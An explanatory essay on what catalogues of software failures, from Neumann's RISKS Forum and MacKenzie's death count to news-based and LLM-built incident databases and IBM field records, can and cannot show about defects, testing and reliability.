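# What catalogues of software failures show about defects that reach users

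## Defects, failures and what an incident catalogue can show

Almost every large program reaches its users with mistakes still in it. Many of those mistakes never matter. Others make the program visibly do the wrong thing, and occasionally someone records it, such as a journalist in a newspaper, an engineer in a repair log, or a manufacturer in a report to a regulator. Since the 1970s people have gathered these records into catalogues, which include lists, databases and research datasets. They have used the catalogues to argue about why software goes wrong, how much testing helps, and how much harm to expect from autonomous machines, such as driverless cars, that act without a person approving each action. How far those arguments hold depends on how a mistake leads to an event that someone can record, and on which of those events people do record.

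### From defect to incident

A defect is a flaw in code, design, requirements or configuration that can cause wrong behaviour. (Programmers mostly say "bug", and much of the research literature says "fault".) In an invented example, a small program in a hospital's vaccine refrigerator sounds an alarm when the inside has been too warm for 30 minutes. The program counts the minutes since it was last switched on, but the counter can't go above 65,535, so after about 45 and a half days it starts again from zero. When the temperature gets too high, the program stores the current count. Every minute after that, it subtracts the stored count from the current one, and it sounds the alarm when the difference reaches 30. The program has a defect because the programmer forgot that the counter returns to zero.

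The defect has no effect for weeks. Then someone leaves the door ajar when the counter stands at 65,520. Half an hour later the counter reads 14, and subtracting the first reading from the second gives −65,506 instead of 30. That wrong number is an error, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is wrong behaviour that a user or operator can observe, and here it occurs when the alarm should sound but doesn't. If a nurse finds a tray of spoiled vaccine in the morning and somebody records the event, it becomes an incident, meaning a recorded event in which a failure harmed someone or something, or nearly did.

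The sequence can stop at any step. Somebody may shut the door after twenty minutes, so that the program discards the wrong number before using it. A second thermometer with its own alarm may alert the nurse in time. Avižienis and colleagues allow for both errors that the program overwrites or never uses and redundancy that designers add on purpose or by accident. They stress that many errors never cause a failure. Even if the vaccine does spoil, the nurse may throw it out, restart the refrigerator and tell nobody.

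Writers do not agree on what these words mean. Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, surveyed 156 papers and found several competing vocabularies. In one standard engineering glossary, "error" means what Avižienis and colleagues call a fault. A percentage of "errors" may therefore refer to flaws in code in one study and to wrong internal states in another.

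### What testing does

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they should be. Testers of the refrigerator might switch it on, warm it for forty minutes and hear the alarm. They could repeat this a thousand times without finding the defect, because each test starts with the counter near zero. The defect is triggered only when a warm spell begins in the last half hour of a 45-day cycle, or about one starting minute in 2,200. A defect still present at release is called a residual defect. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most residual defects in large, complex software need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests to trigger them, and engineers can find them very hard to reproduce.

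Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore only sample the inputs, and whole classes of awkward ones may go untried. Dijkstra also argued that a program is less likely to be correct the more components it has. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p to the power N. A program with a thousand components, each with a 99.9% chance of being correct, would have about a 37% chance of being correct.

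The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that the saying is too strong if taken literally, because a function with few enough inputs can be tested on all of them. The refrigerator's subtraction is such a function. It takes two counter readings, which makes about 4.3 billion possible pairs, and a computer that checked a million pairs a second would finish in a little over an hour and find the defect. But someone has to think of testing that subtraction on its own, and the test would not cover the rest of the program. Tests also can't catch a wrong idea of what the program should do. If the vaccine spoils after 20 minutes and the requirements specify 30, a program that meets the requirements exactly passes every test but still sounds the alarm too late. A long run of tests without a failure justifies some confidence, and statisticians can calculate how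 much, though for rare failures it is less than one would like.

### How entries get into a catalogue

Catalogues compiled from news stories are the easiest to start because they need no other source. Examples include the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. These catalogues cover a wide range of incidents in little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) reports that the entries lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need, and support broad classification at best. The entries also favour what reporters notice. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a bias towards large, English-speaking companies, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of harm to children, describes one towards sudden, alarming or legally visible events. Gradual harms, such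 as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely involve a single event that reporters could cover.

An engineer's trouble ticket opens when a customer or operator reports wrong behaviour, and it stays open until somebody repairs the program or gives up. Whoever works on it can read the code and the logs, so tickets usually explain the cause much better than newspaper reports can. But outsiders seldom see them. Feinbube and colleagues found that engineers at the companies they worked with were often bound by nondisclosure agreements and reluctant to share what they knew about failures. There is also no ticket for a failure if the user restarts the program and carries on without reporting it.

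Manufacturers, importers and hospitals in the United States must report certain harmful events involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients may do so voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* against using the reports to calculate rates, track them over time or compare devices. Some events go unreported despite the legal duty, and nobody knows how often each device is used. A report also does not establish that the device caused the harm.

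Aviation has a voluntary reporting scheme alongside its compulsory ones. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, pays for it, NASA runs it, and pilots who report within ten days get limited immunity from enforcement. The immunity encourages reports of mistakes that journalists would never hear about. In one entry in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a search-and-rescue drone pilot reread the team's flight permit at home and realised that it did not cover the place where they had just given a demonstration.

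Finally, researchers build their own datasets, mostly from other people's defect reports. They choose projects, search the reports for keywords, read the results and sort them by cause. *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (Amusuo, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 52 such studies. Only 3 examined proprietary software, only 10 reused categories from earlier work, and only 19 had more than one author analyse the data independently. Keyword searches are also imprecise. One team's search returned 1,010 code changes, of which 204 were relevant. When a study attributes 30% of failures to some cause, that figure depends on which projects and labels the researchers chose, as well as on which failures users reported.

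### Existence claims and frequency claims

An existence claim is a claim that a kind of failure can happen, and one well-documented case proves it. If an engineer recovers the counter readings from the refrigerator with the silent alarm, those readings are enough to prove that such a failure can happen. They reveal almost nothing about how often it happens, which would be a frequency claim.

NASA warns that its aviation reports cannot show how often a kind of event occurs. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but cannot tell whether that is over half of all such events or a small fraction. The number of reports does give a minimum: if 881 reports of one kind of event arrive in a year (NASA's made-up figure), at least 881 such events took place. The FAA likewise considers the reports a poor guide to distributions and trends but a good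 way to find hazards.

A catalogue's count is a reliable minimum only if its entries are true and distinct. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* acknowledges that public collections of AI incidents may record related events separately, and neither NASA nor the FDA verifies every report it receives. Claims that a kind of failure exists also depend on true entries, so one investigated case can be better evidence than many unchecked ones.

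### The arithmetic of a recorded count

Getting from a count to a frequency takes two more numbers. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, machine-years or conversations. Reporting probability is the chance that a given catalogue records an event that did happen. With the harm rate defined as harmful events divided by exposure,

**expected recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability.**

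The count is "expected" because the actual count varies by chance. If the product is 20 and the events are independent, a year with 15 or 25 entries would not be unusual. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use the same three factors in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and object that raw incident counts do not separate them.

Suppose a catalogue has 20 entries about delivery robots in one year and 40 in the next. The table gives one invented history for the first year and three for the second.

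| | Hours of use | Harmful events per million hours | Harmful events | Reporting probability | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Year 2, more use and more press interest | 20 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Year 2, much more use | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 2, worse robots | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |

The count doubles in all three cases. With more use and more press interest, the harm rate halves and the number of harmful events stays the same. With much more use alone, the harm rate also halves, but the number of harmful events doubles. With worse robots, the harm rate rises, which is the obvious reading of the doubled count. To tell which case is true, a reader has to find the hours of use and the reporting probability outside the catalogue.

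Chatbots may have responded better to Americans seeking help over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025 than in 2024, even though matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those that got a bad answer, meaning one that encouraged the user or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. By their estimate, the share that went badly fell from 60% to a third. The estimate is rough. The entire fall comes from OpenAI's published grading of its own models' answers, which the researchers assumed also applied to every other company's chatbots.

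The probability that an incident gets reported changes over time, which makes it harder to compare years. If a catalogue always caught one event in ten, the ratio between two years' counts would be unaffected, and only exposure would be needed to compare their rates. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine may stop being news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, lists both as biases of the AI Incident Database. Entries also arrive days to months after the event, which makes the latest months look quieter than they were. The model in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) includes a correction for the delay and uses Google search trends to gauge attention. That seems sensible, though search traffic is a rough proxy for the chance that somebody files a report.

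### Selection effects and hindsight

Reporting probability also differs between kinds of event within the same year. Suppose that wrong settings cause 1,000 harmful events with the delivery robots, mostly crushed parcels and scraped cars, and the catalogue records 2% of them. Faulty sensors cause 100, mostly collisions with pedestrians, and the catalogue records 20%. Each cause then has 20 entries, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the two cause equally many harmful events. Knowing the exposure would not help, because both causes operate over the same hours. Correcting the comparison requires dividing each count by its own reporting probability, which hardly any catalogue provides.

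A selection effect is a difference between recorded events and all events that arises from how events come to be recorded. In NASA's example, near-collisions seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know about the reporting scheme and are more willing to use it. Severity and self-interest also affect which events are reported. The FAA notes that some people report after breaking a rule to reduce their own culpability. Several effects of this kind influence which AI incidents reach a database.

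All catalogues of failures in use share a selection effect, however diligent the reporters, because they omit the defects that testing caught. If a catalogue lists a hundred failures that testing let through, testers may have caught a hundred other defects or a hundred thousand. Judging how well testing works requires data on the defects it caught as well as those it missed.

Missed defects also look easier to catch after a failure than before it, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. Once the vaccine has spoiled, anyone can name the test that would have saved it: leave the refrigerator running for 46 days and open the door at the right minute. Beforehand, nothing distinguished that test from the many others the testers might have tried. Accident investigators face the same difficulty. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes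 them as reasoning backwards, often from incomplete facts, to a plausible chain of causes. So when a study reports that a simple test would have exposed most of the failures in its catalogue, it matters how many equally simple tests the testers would have had to run before reaching that one.

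## Peter Neumann's list and other collections from the press

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California, collected computer failures for about fifty years, mostly from newspapers. Other people have since counted the deaths in his collection, copied entries from it, and built much larger collections from news archives. Nearly every entry in these catalogues exists because a journalist thought a failure was worth a story, so newsworthiness is the selection effect to watch for in all of them. Some cataloguers found ways to check how strong it is.

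### From editorials to an index

Neumann founded *Software Engineering Notes*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, in 1976 and edited it for 18 years, according to Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)*. At first he mentioned failures only occasionally, in his letters from the editor. In June 1983, when he was due to speak on a panel about computers and human safety, he went back through the old issues and picked out the most interesting cases. The resulting list, Neumann's *Computer Disasters* (1983), has about twenty entries, a few of them from memory, and most of its references are to his own editorials. The entries include a car recall over a defect in a brake computer and a simulation of the F-16 fighter in which the plane flipped over when it crossed the equator. He ended the list by asking readers to send him more cases.

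In August 1985 Neumann started the RISKS Forum, an electronic digest in which he selected, edited and commented on what readers sent. The second issue, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), opens with his summary of a month's newspapers. The summary includes a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant that injured 135 people. The plant's program could not yet recognise the escaping chemical, and the operator misread its output. Much of the rest of the issue is an argument about whether software for missile defence could ever work.

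Even a failure covered by newspapers could be missing from the digest. In the same issue a reader, Scott Rose, asked why nobody had written in about a cut cable that had disrupted air traffic control at Aurora, Illinois, and led to several close calls. The *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* had both covered it. Rose guessed that each reader had assumed a dozen others would send it. A failure reached RISKS only if a journalist wrote about it and a reader then forwarded the story, so its chance of appearing was the product of those two probabilities.

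Neumann condensed the material into an index of one-line summaries, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015). Each line has a reference and a string of codes. An exclamation mark means that somebody died, an asterisk that somebody could have died, and a dollar sign that the failure cost money. Letters give the cause: *f* for a flaw in design or implementation, *r* for a problem with requirements, *m* for a hardware malfunction, *i* for confusion between person and machine, *h* for an accidental human mistake, and *a* for animals. Neumann used *a* for an incident in which a turtle got tangled in a discarded beacon and set off a Coast Guard search.

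An entry can have several codes, and Neumann marked where he was unsure. He coded a five-day software crash at the Canadian grocery chain Sobeys as "m/f?", which leaves open whether hardware or software was at fault. A summary of a newspaper story often doesn't have enough detail to settle such a question, so a tally of the codes to find the most common cause of failure would include many guesses.

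The index also fell behind. In January 2015 Neumann warned at the top that it lacked many recent cases and that maintaining it had become "increasingly labor intensive". The section of recent items he had yet to merge into the rest still contained entries from 2001. Any drop in entries for the later years would therefore mostly reflect his workload. The digest continued until 2026, with an issue on 12 April. Neumann died that May at 93, the Daily Tribune reported in *Cybersecurity pioneer Peter Neumann dies at 93* (2026). In August the list owner of the RISKS Forum (2026) wrote that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was looking for a way to continue.

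### How entries were checked

According to the masthead of the 1993 issue that carried Rob Kling's *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science* (1993), contributions should be relevant, sound, in good taste and objective. In practice, Neumann published first and relied on readers to object.

Bob Carter, a reader at Rutgers University, was one of the first to object. The opening issue had repeated an item from *Software Engineering Notes*, headlined "Jealous Computer Zaps its Creator", about a Chinese engineer whose computer electrocuted him after he built a newer one. Carter called it a tabloid joke that had no place in a serious list of failures. Neumann printed the complaint with a reply, in which he conceded that he sometimes indulged in levity as the newsletter's editor. He also wrote, without giving a source, that a computer did appear to have electrocuted an engineer in China, which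 made the case interesting.

An existence claim needs stronger checking than this. In the index, Neumann says that some incidents need further study, flags a few as "bogus???" and asks for corrections. But people can easily lose the flags when they copy an entry. Nachum Dershowitz's *Software Horror Stories*, a web page by a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, lists more than a hundred failures, dozens of them from *Software Engineering Notes* and RISKS. Some entries link to reports on well-known accidents, such as the explosion of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Others begin "Rumor has it", including one about a military plane that flipped over when crossing the equator. In Neumann's 1983 list, this happened in a simulation.

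### MacKenzie's count of deaths

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, tried to count deaths in computer-related accidents using Neumann's material. He published the study as *Computer-related accidental death* (1994) in *Science and Public Policy*, and it also appears in his book *Knowing Machines*. He searched every issue of *Software Engineering Notes* for deaths up to the end of 1992, checked them against Neumann's indexes, and looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each.

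His results depend largely on his definitions. He counted deaths because newspapers cover them better than injuries and because they often lead to inquiries. "Accidental" deaths excluded those caused by weapons working as intended, even when the victims were civilian bystanders. The social scientist Brian Martin, reviewing the book, thought these terms too narrow. A "computer" was any programmable electronic device, including a pacemaker. A death was "computer-related" if a computer contributed to it, even if there were other causes or the computer had not malfunctioned, so a death caused by an operator misunderstanding a working system could qualify.

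MacKenzie had to use judgement in applying these rules. Patients died on the days in 1992 when a new dispatch system for London's ambulances failed, and Dershowitz lists inadequate software testing as the cause of death. MacKenzie left the case out because the coroners seem to have thought that faster ambulances would not have saved those patients. When he could find no good investigation, he usually kept the case and graded the evidence as poor. His table therefore includes an electrocution in China in about 1984, for which the cause is unclear and the evidence is graded "very poor". It was reported in the same issue of the newsletter as the story of the jealous computer.

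The total came to 1,075 deaths, plus some "tens" of cancer patients at one English hospital.

| Main computer-related cause | Deaths | Where most of them come from |
|---|---|---|
| Physical failure or interference | 48 | 22 in US military helicopters and 20 on a British warship |
| Software error | 30 | 28 in a missile attack on a US barracks and 2 from a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25 |
| Interaction between people and computers | 988 plus "tens" | 816 in three airliners |
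| Too little information | 9 | Eight poorly documented cases |

MacKenzie gave the result as 1,100 ± 1,000. He set the error range by judgement, without a statistical basis. Stricter definitions could exclude most of the cases, but he thought only bizarre ones would bring the total much below 100. He also thought deaths missing from the newsletter could add about another thousand but not much more, since Neumann's correspondents were unlikely to have overlooked a disaster with hundreds of victims.

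In 1991, a defect in the Patriot air defence system led to 28 deaths at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The system counted time in tenths of a second since its last restart, then multiplied the count by one tenth to convert it to seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the result had a small error that grew with the count. An upgrade added a more accurate conversion routine, but the programmers left it out in one place, so different parts of the tracking calculation used times that drifted apart. After more than 100 hours of continuous running, the radar was searching the wrong area for an incoming Scud missile, and the battery did not fire. Restarting the system took at most 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The Army had known about the problem, but officials presumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

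About 3% of the deaths fall under software error, but this is weak evidence that software is a minor danger, because the percentages depend heavily on the three airliners. One flew into a mountain in Antarctica in 1979, Soviet air defences shot down another in 1983 after it strayed off course, and an American warship shot down the third in 1988. Without them the total would be about 260 plus the "tens". The two incidents under software error are also too few for a stable percentage. Another as deadly as Dhahran would have nearly doubled the figure.

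MacKenzie's categories also differ from the previous section's definition of a defect, which includes design flaws. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. The display showed both settings as two-digit numbers. MacKenzie reasonably put the crash under human-computer interaction, but the display was arguably a design defect, and Airbus's interface now uses four digits for the descent rate. MacKenzie also suspected that investigators miss some software errors because, unlike broken parts, they leave no physical trace.

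### What makes a failure news

MacKenzie knew that the newsletter covered little beyond the English-language press, and he expected it to miss factory accidents, in which usually only one person dies and the employer may prefer to keep quiet. But when he checked with robot manufacturers and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, he found that the newsletter had covered fatal robot accidents reasonably well and had even overreported them. From the limited British and French data he could find, he concluded that it greatly underreported deaths involving ordinary computer-controlled machinery, such as hoists, palletisers and log saws. He thought this was probably the most important gap in his data.

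The comparison is useful because the two kinds of accident are alike. In both, a worker typically reaches into a machine that has stopped but still has power, and it starts again. MacKenzie thought robot deaths got more coverage because the press regarded a killer robot as news. A reader who relied on the press alone would have overestimated how much of the danger came from robots.

The press reports less serious failures even more rarely. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on occupational safety, cites Neumann and observes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. MacKenzie found that one British dataset of accidents with automated equipment had 14 major injuries and 40 minor ones for every death, and newspapers would report very few injuries of that kind.

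He also had no figures for exposure, such as hours of work near robots or miles flown on automatic navigation, so he could not calculate a rate of harm. He concluded only that computer-related accidents had so far been a minor cause of death. By comparison, traffic killed 4,274 people in the United Kingdom in 1992 alone. He attributed the low toll to engineers who distrusted computers and surrounded them with mechanical interlocks and backups. If he was right, the death count is a poor measure of how many defects the software had, and it gives no assurance about later systems whose designers trust the software more.

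### Thirty years of glitches

For *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News*, Ko, Dosono and Duriseti (2014) searched three large archives of English-language news from January 1980 to July 2012, rather than depending on readers to forward stories. To choose a search word, they tried eight and read 260 articles for each. Software was the subject of 60% of the articles containing "glitch", 11% of those containing "bug", because most of the bugs were insects or illnesses, and 2% of those containing "error", so they searched for "glitch" alone.

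This gave them 386,381 articles from 6,882 sources. A program then grouped articles about the same event into 58,577 clusters by linking any two that had moderately similar wording and appeared within a week of each other. The researchers read every cluster with six or more articles and a random sample of the smaller ones, 6,705 in all, which took about 1,000 hours. Of the clusters they read, 3,977 (59%) were about software. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 35,000 such clusters.

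Most of the stories were about inconvenience. Two in five reported a delay, typically of hours or days, and one in eight reported a loss of money, goods or data. Deaths appeared in 47 stories, injuries in 39, and lost access to food or shelter in 28. Ko and colleagues estimate that a story reporting at least one of these three harms appears about once a month. That estimate may be low for what the press printed, because their separate figures for the three harms would add up to more than two stories a month if none overlapped.

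Their estimate of the number of deaths, however, is probably much too high. The 47 stories reported at least 1,691 deaths, and the researchers scaled this up to about 15,000 for the whole collection. But they had already read every heavily covered story, and a plane crash with 200 victims is nearly always heavily covered. Multiplying by nine to allow for the stories they had not read assumes that, for each such crash, there were eight more like it among the stories with five articles or fewer. MacKenzie had thought 2,000 a generous figure for deaths up to 1992, although the two totals cover different periods and use different definitions.

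Searching for "glitch" kept out articles about insects, but it also missed many about software failures. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that articles about privacy and security tend not to use the word, so their study mostly leaves out those failures. The search also missed most of the other failures. By their figures for one archive, the seven words they rejected would have found about 49,000 articles about software, compared with 30,000 for "glitch", though many articles must contain more than one of the words. "Glitch" also suggests something small and temporary, so a reporter may well use it for a delayed tax refund and avoid it in a story about a fatal crash.

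The amount of press coverage a failure received was a poor guide to the harm it did. By far the most covered story, with 17,193 articles, was the aftermath of the year 2000 bug. People had feared that programs storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century, but the researchers note that there were few notable consequences. Electronic voting took several of the other top places, and the late delivery of results at the Atlanta Olympics was in the top ten. Only one of the hundred most covered stories, the sudden acceleration of Toyota cars, involved deaths.

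The number of stories rose through the 1990s, peaked in 2000 and then fell. The fall came from North America, where the count dropped from several hundred stories a month to about 100, while Asia, India and Africa made up a growing share. Part of that growth may only reflect the North American decline, because the statistical tests compare each region's share of all stories.

Ko and colleagues think North American software may have improved, since testing had matured and the increases in reported failures were in places where the software was new. They also suggest that journalists may have lost interest once everybody had used a computer and knew that computers fail, or that private companies may have become better at hiding their failures. Shrinking newspapers could also explain the decline in coverage, although the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, which still had the money to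 cover software failures, also ran fewer of these stories. News archives alone can't settle the question, because each of these explanations would produce the same decline in stories.

### A database built by a language model

*FAIL* (Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to read the news because doing so by hand is slow. The system searched Google News for 13 keywords in articles published by 11 large outlets from 2010 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then classified each article by whether it was about a software failure and whether it had enough detail to analyse. The system merged articles about the same incident, first by comparing numerical representations of their summaries and then by prompting the model. The model then filled in a report on each incident, with free-text fields such as causes and repairs, and multiple-choice labels taken largely from the taxonomy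 of Avižienis and colleagues.

The search found 137,427 articles. About 6,500 passed the first test and 4,184 passed the second, and these described 2,457 incidents. The run cost $590, or about 25 cents an incident. The researchers estimated that adding another year would cost around $50, which is cheap enough that a catalogue need not fall behind as Neumann's index did.

The model was fairly accurate at extracting facts but less accurate at choosing articles. In a test on 76 articles, it found all 50 that were about software failures, but it also accepted 11 of the 26 that weren't. It recovered about 90% of the facts that two human analysts had found, and few of its statements were plainly wrong. It did worst on causes outside the software, such as management decisions, where it recovered 68%. The analysts had trouble with these too, and their answers overlapped by only 40%, presumably because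 news stories contain little about such causes. Articles were sometimes merged incorrectly, and one incident, supposedly an attack on Sony's PlayStation network, included many articles about unrelated cyberattacks. Four in five incidents are based on a single article.

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues put the most stress on their finding that failures recur. The model labelled 85% of the incidents as similar to another failure, at the same organisation in 77% of cases and at a different one in 53%. Neumann had the same impression from his own list. But the model could only work from the articles, so the percentage depends on how often reporters mention an earlier failure, and a repeated failure is more newsworthy than a first. "Similar" is also used loosely. A faulty upgrade to parking machines in Worcester, England, which charged about 1,500 drivers twice, counts as recurring because there had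 been other trouble with parking payments. The labels for causes can't show whether one lesson would have prevented both failures, because they fit nearly every incident. The model attributed 95% of incidents at least partly to system design and 98% to something inside the system.

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues also conclude that the consequences of software failures have become more severe, based on a comparison of their incidents with the stories in the "glitch" study. The share with a death rose from 1.2% to 5%, the share with an injury rose from 1% to 13%, and the share with no listed consequence fell from about half to 5%. The comparison doesn't support their conclusion, because the two studies selected stories differently. The newer study discarded articles with little detail, and reporters give more detail to serious events. It drew on 11 big outlets, while the older one had thousands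 of sources, many of them small. One of its most productive keywords was "hack", and half of its incidents involved somebody who meant to do harm. It also counted stolen data as lost property, which helps explain why two thirds of its incidents involved a loss of property. The two studies overlap for 2010 to 2012, so running both searches on those years would show how much of the difference comes from method.

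The same keyword affects work that builds on the database. Detloff (2024), in *Exploring the extent of similarities in software failures across industries using LLMs*, used a language model to sort the incidents into ten types, and the model classified 76% of 90 test articles correctly. Security vulnerabilities were the most common type in finance, healthcare, government and three other sectors, while ordinary functional bugs were more common in transport. Detloff therefore recommends that companies put more effort into security. That may be good advice, but a search for "hack" would have found plenty of security failures in any industry that journalists write about.

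## IBM's field records and defects too rare for testing to find

Newspaper catalogues don't record how much the software was used, so readers cannot turn their counts of failures into rates. IBM could calculate rates because its mainframe customers reported failures, its engineers traced the reports to defects in the code, and the company knew how long customers had run each product. Edward Adams, an IBM researcher, used these records in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984) to work out whether all customers should install the repair for a defect that one of them had found.

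### How rare most of the defects were

Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce Adams's results for nine of IBM's most widely used products. According to them, Adams traced each failure in several years of reports to its origin. He assumed that each defect causes failures at random moments, at its own average rate, and estimated how many defects had high rates and how many had low ones. Very low rates can be estimated when many machines run the same product. If 10,000 machines run it for a year, a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on any one machine will cause about two failures among them.

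The table gives the averages for the nine products.

| Average time between failures from one defect, on one machine | Share of defects | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
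| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column is each share of defects divided by the time between failures, scaled to add up to 100%. About 62% of the defects cause a failure once in 1,580 years or less often, and together they account for only 3% of failures. The 1.4% of defects that cause a failure at least once in five years account for more than half. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) points out that a company could therefore remove over 60% of the defects and cut the failure rate by less than 3%.

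The share of defects in the rarest group was very similar across the nine products, ranging from 31.2% to 34.3%. Some of that regularity may come from the statistical model, since the rates are estimates. But customers' reports aren't the only evidence that failure rates vary widely between defects. Nagel and Skrivan found the same in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Software reliability*, by running programs repeatedly on fresh random inputs.

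Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from fixing a small number of high-rate defects, which customers found early. Once a product had been used for some hundreds of months in total, a typical customer did better to wait until a defect caused trouble before repairing it, partly because repairs can introduce new defects. For example, a repair that removes a defect causing one failure every 5,000 years, but has a one in 1,000 chance of adding a defect that causes one every five years, adds as many failures on average as it removes. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to earlier repairs, but in his abstract Adams claims only that repairs can cause additional problems, so the stronger claim needs some caution.

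### Rare in the laboratory, common among customers

Suppose a program has a defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 machine-years, and testers run the program for 20 machine-years, say on 40 machines for six months. Their chance of seeing the failure is 1 − e^(−20/5,000), or about 0.4%. Once 50,000 customers install the program, the failure happens about ten times a year. The testers would have needed almost 3,500 machine-years for an even chance of finding the defect before release.

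A program may have many such defects. With a thousand of them, each machine would fail about once in five years. The testers would see about four failures in their 20 machine-years, repair the four defects responsible, and release the program with 996 left.

Cobb and Mills think testers should stop looking for rare defects and draw their tests at random from the ways people are expected to use the program. Such tests tend to find the defects that users would meet most often. They calculate that this lengthens the time between failures about 21 times as fast as trying to cover every path through the code. They assume that path-by-path testing is equally likely to find any defect, and they give every failure the same weight. Equal weighting may be good enough for a payroll program, but not for the Patriot battery at Dhahran, where one rare failure mattered more than many common ones.

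### What a run of tests without a failure proves

Suppose a program fails on each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this equal to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

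**p ≈ 3/n.**

If a program passes a thousand tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about three times in a thousand, because at any higher rate a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. The same calculation works for hours of running or miles driven without a crash. After twenty machine-years without a failure, the rate could still be 0.15 failures per machine per year, or 7,500 failures a year among 50,000 customers.

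The tests must also resemble real use, and somebody must notice every failure. If the alarm passed 10,000 tests on vaccine refrigerators that had just been switched on, it would seem to fail in fewer than one in 3,300 warm spells, although the true figure is about one in 2,200.

### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

In civil aviation, a critical flight system must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to check this. A system that just meets the requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. By the 3/n bound, they would have to test for three times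 as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Extrapolating from earlier repairs did not solve this problem when Butler and Finelli tried it on Nagel and Skrivan's data. They used a "reliability growth model", which fits a curve to the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers repair defects. One program's failure probability fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% over six stages of repair, and the fitted curve reached the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But each remaining defect takes longer to find than the last, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the corresponding time was between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

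Another possibility is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails on one run in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But programmers given the same problem may well make the same mistakes. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also couldn't safely assume independence after a long run without a joint failure. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are a thousand times as common as independence implies, yet testers would probably see none in 100 years.

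Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what someone should believe after a period without failures. If an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. Its chance of surviving a ten-hour flight is about 99%, far below the 99.9999999% that aviation requires.

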